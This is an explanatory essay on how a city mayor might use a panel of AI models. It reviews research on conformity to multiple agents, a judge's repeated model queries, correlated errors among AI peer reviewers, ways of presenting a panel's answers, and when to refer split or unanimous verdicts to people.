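People who faced several opposing agents moved further towards the agents' view than people who faced one. When the agents shared a participant's view, larger groups made that view more extreme. Since the arguments were the same, the extra effect must have come from the number of agents. Participants reported more pressure to fit in with a group, and younger people were easier to persuade. But five agents shifted opinion no more than three did, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved away from them.

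So five models that repeat one argument about unequal patrols might move the mayor more than one model would, even though the mayor would learn nothing more about patrols. The experiment didn't test the effect of a dissenting model, because the agents in each discussion all took the same side. A live conversation may also create more social pressure than a written report.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants often treated agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability, but the paper cites research on social issues in which people did not. People may take agreement as evidence on factual questions and feel it as group pressure on contested ones. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the results, and a panel could sway the mayor through either evidence or pressure.

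The reasons given for an answer influence people separately from the answer itself. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. One group answered alone. The others first heard answers from several actors on a video call, from a supposed AI that gave no reasons, or from a supposed AI that gave a sentence or two of reasons. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On most dilemmas, the researchers scripted answers that went against what people who answered alone tended to say.

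The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave bare answers. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the description of the conformity score is confusing. The score measures distance from answers derived from the people who had no advice, yet a smaller distance counts as more conformity. If the main result holds, a mayor who asks for reasons can examine them, but they will also be more persuasive than a bare verdict, perhaps even if they are only a one-sentence appeal to a principle.

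### Thirty answers about two words

A US judge has consulted a small panel and published the results. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter and demanded the money in the till. Federal guidelines lengthen a robber's sentence if anyone was "physically restrained" during the crime. Deleon never touched the cashier, but the appeals court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it to. Calvert (2024) explains in *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* that Judge Kevin Newsom accepted this but thought those decisions had misread the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

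Newsom's separate opinion describes how he consulted AI models about the phrase "physically restrained". No reputable dictionary defines it, and a phrase can mean more than its separate words suggest, as "dark matter" does. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation*, he first asked ChatGPT, which gave roughly the definition he already had in mind. He did not want to trust the answer merely because it agreed with him, so he asked Claude, which gave much the same answer. When he repeated the question, Claude's answer differed slightly in style and detail. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each.

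The 30 answers varied in wording but had what Newsom called a "common core". They all took the phrase to require tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some device or instrument. He gave two reasons not to worry about the variation. The first was that a model's wording depends partly on chance, and a setting controls how much its answers vary. The second was that he thought the variation made the models more useful, because millions of Americans asked for a definition would also differ in detail while agreeing on the core. He proposed using models alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

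The first reason undermines the second. If someone turned the setting down, a model's ten answers would be nearly identical, even though Americans' use of the phrase hadn't changed. The spread of the answers therefore can't measure how much speakers differ. Ten answers from one model mainly show how that model tends to answer one wording of a question. The rewording tests described earlier showed that a verdict can stay the same when the question is repeated and still change when the instructions do.

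Newsom also asked the models to define "physically restrained", but the case depended on how the phrase applied to the robbery. Someone who defines it by ropes and handcuffs might still apply it to a cashier who is too afraid to move. Describing the robbery to the models in several neutral ways would have tested this more directly. A survey of Americans could at least check the answer to Newsom's question. Evidence about usage can't settle the contested normative question of whether a robber who holds someone at gunpoint deserves the same extra punishment as one who ties them up.

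In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman direct much of their criticism at the chat window, which shows one final answer from one model, hides the randomness behind it, and makes answers hard to compare, archive and reproduce. A single answer can also anchor a judge's thinking, and they cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentencing at least as much as precedent did. They recommend open-source tools that show many answers side by side and highlight where they overlap, and argue that these would have made Newsom's experiment quicker and more transparent.

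Newsom avoided some of these problems by asking three models repeatedly and printing the answers in an appendix. Another concern is harder to answer. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where they are less certain and so more likely to rely on it, and where the models may be more likely to fail. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the mayor, who would be unlikely to consult five models about an easy decision. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study of a Chinese court where judges decided first and then had a model justify the decision, and a panel would give such a judge five justifications to choose from.

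### Eight reviewers of the same papers

Scientific peer review is a better comparison for the mayor's question than guessing incomes, because a reviewer both checks facts, such as whether a proof works, and judges whether the result matters. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) gave up to eight models from different families 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences, and compared the results with what the human reviewers and decision-makers had recorded.

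Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The researchers then had the models complete the later stages of review, in which reviewers read the paper's defence and discuss it. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. An editor could easily conclude from this convergence that the discussion had made the ratings more reliable. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing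 out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

They also had nine models act as the official who reads the reviews and decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected based on the AI reviews, but a majority rejected it after reading the human reviews.

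The comparison favours the human reviews. The conference officials had read those reviews before making their decisions, so adjudicators who also read them were likely to agree with the officials more often, even if the AI reviews were just as good. Newsroom America adds that the main measure of missed weaknesses does not count problems that only the models noticed.

Human reviewers may not be the right standard either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews written by well-paid experts and rated unusually highly by editors and authors. The two findings are compatible, because one AI review may be better than one human review even if seven more AI reviews add little. An editor who believed both would add one AI review to the human ones rather than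 get eight AI reviews. The AAAI-26 conference did something similar when it added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

Similar reviewers are also easier to please all at once. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found excessive agreement among AI reviews for another conference, and found that having a model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A software company bidding for the city's contract could have a model rewrite its proposal too, and a panel of five would offer little protection if all five favored the same changes.

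### Three ways to present the same answers

Suppose four members of the mayor's panel answered no for the mixture of reasons described at the start, and one answered yes because of the harm that burglary does in poor districts. The office could present these answers in three ways.

| Form | What the mayor reads |
|---|---|
| Merged answer | The city should not adopt the software. It may not work, it may be unfair and it costs too much. |
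| Count of votes | Adopt: 1. Do not adopt: 4. |
| Map of positions | Against, because it may not work (2 models). Against, because it is unfair even if it works (1). Against, because of the price (1). In favour, because burglary does most harm in poor districts (1). |

The merged answer reads as if one adviser had raised three objections, although no model made all three. It leaves out the case in favour, and the mayor can't tell whether the synthesizer dropped that case because it was weak or because only one model made it. Perplexity's Model Council reduces this problem by reporting where the models differ and letting users open each full response, but that helps only the users who open them. A merged answer should, however, create less of the group pressure that Song and colleagues found, because users see one voice instead of several.

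A count of the models' verdicts shows whether any model dissented, and anyone can check it. But it leaves out the models' reasons, so a mayor who sees only the count can't tell which objections new evidence could answer. It also leaves out how close each model was to changing sides. Because the count looks like an election result, the mayor may treat the verdicts as independent opinions.

The map gives the mayor the most information, but someone has to decide how to group the arguments. Splitting "unfair" into biased records and unequal patrols makes the opposition seem to have more arguments. An eccentric view looks as common as any other unless the map shows how many models made each argument, but the mayor may simply add up those numbers. A good map would list each argument once, however many models made it, so that repetition adds no weight. Maps also take longer to read. Tsuchiya and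 Baba found that near-even splits confused people, and suggest arranging the reasons so that readers can compare them easily. They warn that a summary that filters out too much disagreement could encourage overreliance.

Whatever the form of presentation, readers can't see an argument that none of the models made, or tell that all five lean the same way. The map may be the most misleading form, because a page of varied reasons looks like a complete debate. In the earlier comparison with newspaper debates, five models told to vary their essays still missed nearly a third of the arguments that only one person had made. The office could add the objections that residents raise at a hearing and mark those that no model had mentioned.

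### Sending disagreements to people

A city with hundreds of decisions to make might let the panel's answer stand when the models agree and ask people to decide when they don't. United Nations University's *From Months to Days* describes a peer-review system that does something similar. When its models disagree, an AI judge picks the most accurate assessment and flags uncertain cases for human review.

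The proposal has some support, because splits between models help to find disputed cases. In the study of political texts described earlier, models disagreed about three times as much where human coders disagreed as where the coders were unanimous. People also have limited time to review questions. The office would still have to choose a threshold for referring a question to people. The policing question would go to them if the office referred every split, but not if it accepted four votes out of five.

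A rule that refers only disagreements misses the cases where the models agree on a wrong answer. In one collection that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. At that rate, a city using the rule would miss 60% of the cases where both models were wrong.

If a panel refers contested questions to people only when its models disagree, a stronger shared lean among the models makes referral less likely. If each of five models independently favours one side 60% of the time, they split on 91% of questions. If each favours that side 95% of the time, they split on only 23%. For example, the dilemma about a cancer patient who was giving up chemotherapy divided people but would split five models only about 4% of the time. In Madur's test of 100 moral scenarios, the five models were unanimous on nine of the ten contemporary policy disputes,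 so this rule would not have referred those nine to people.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses an invented example to show how many good papers a panel can unanimously miss. Three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The number of good papers that all three missed can be estimated from the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate. The first reviewer alone found 30 of these, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. Among the good papers that the second reviewer found, then, the first missed five for every one it found. If the two reviewers' choices were unrelated, the same ratio would hold among the good papers that the second missed. The first found 30 of those, so it would have missed 150. If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the number is higher. At least 150 good papers were therefore among the 800 that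 no reviewer nominated, more than the 120 that the panel found, and checking only the split votes would have found none of them.

The remedy is to check some of the cases where the models agree. In the example, experts who read 192 of the 800 rejected papers at random could expect to find at least 36 good ones. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the first three would add at most 30, though it would probably require far fewer expert reviews.

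The mayor's office could likewise give a random sample of its unanimous verdicts to groups of residents. The residents couldn't prove a verdict wrong, but they could show how often the models were unanimous on a question that divided the public. The residents and the officials who handle referred cases should write down their own answers before they see the panel's. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, advice that split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, so the votes are unlikely to help people much in the closest cases.

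The office could also refer questions to people by subject. It might decide that people will settle any proposal that changes whom the police stop, regardless of the models' answers. It would have to list the subjects before putting any questions to the models, because once officials had seen the answers, they would be tempted to leave off subjects where they liked the result.
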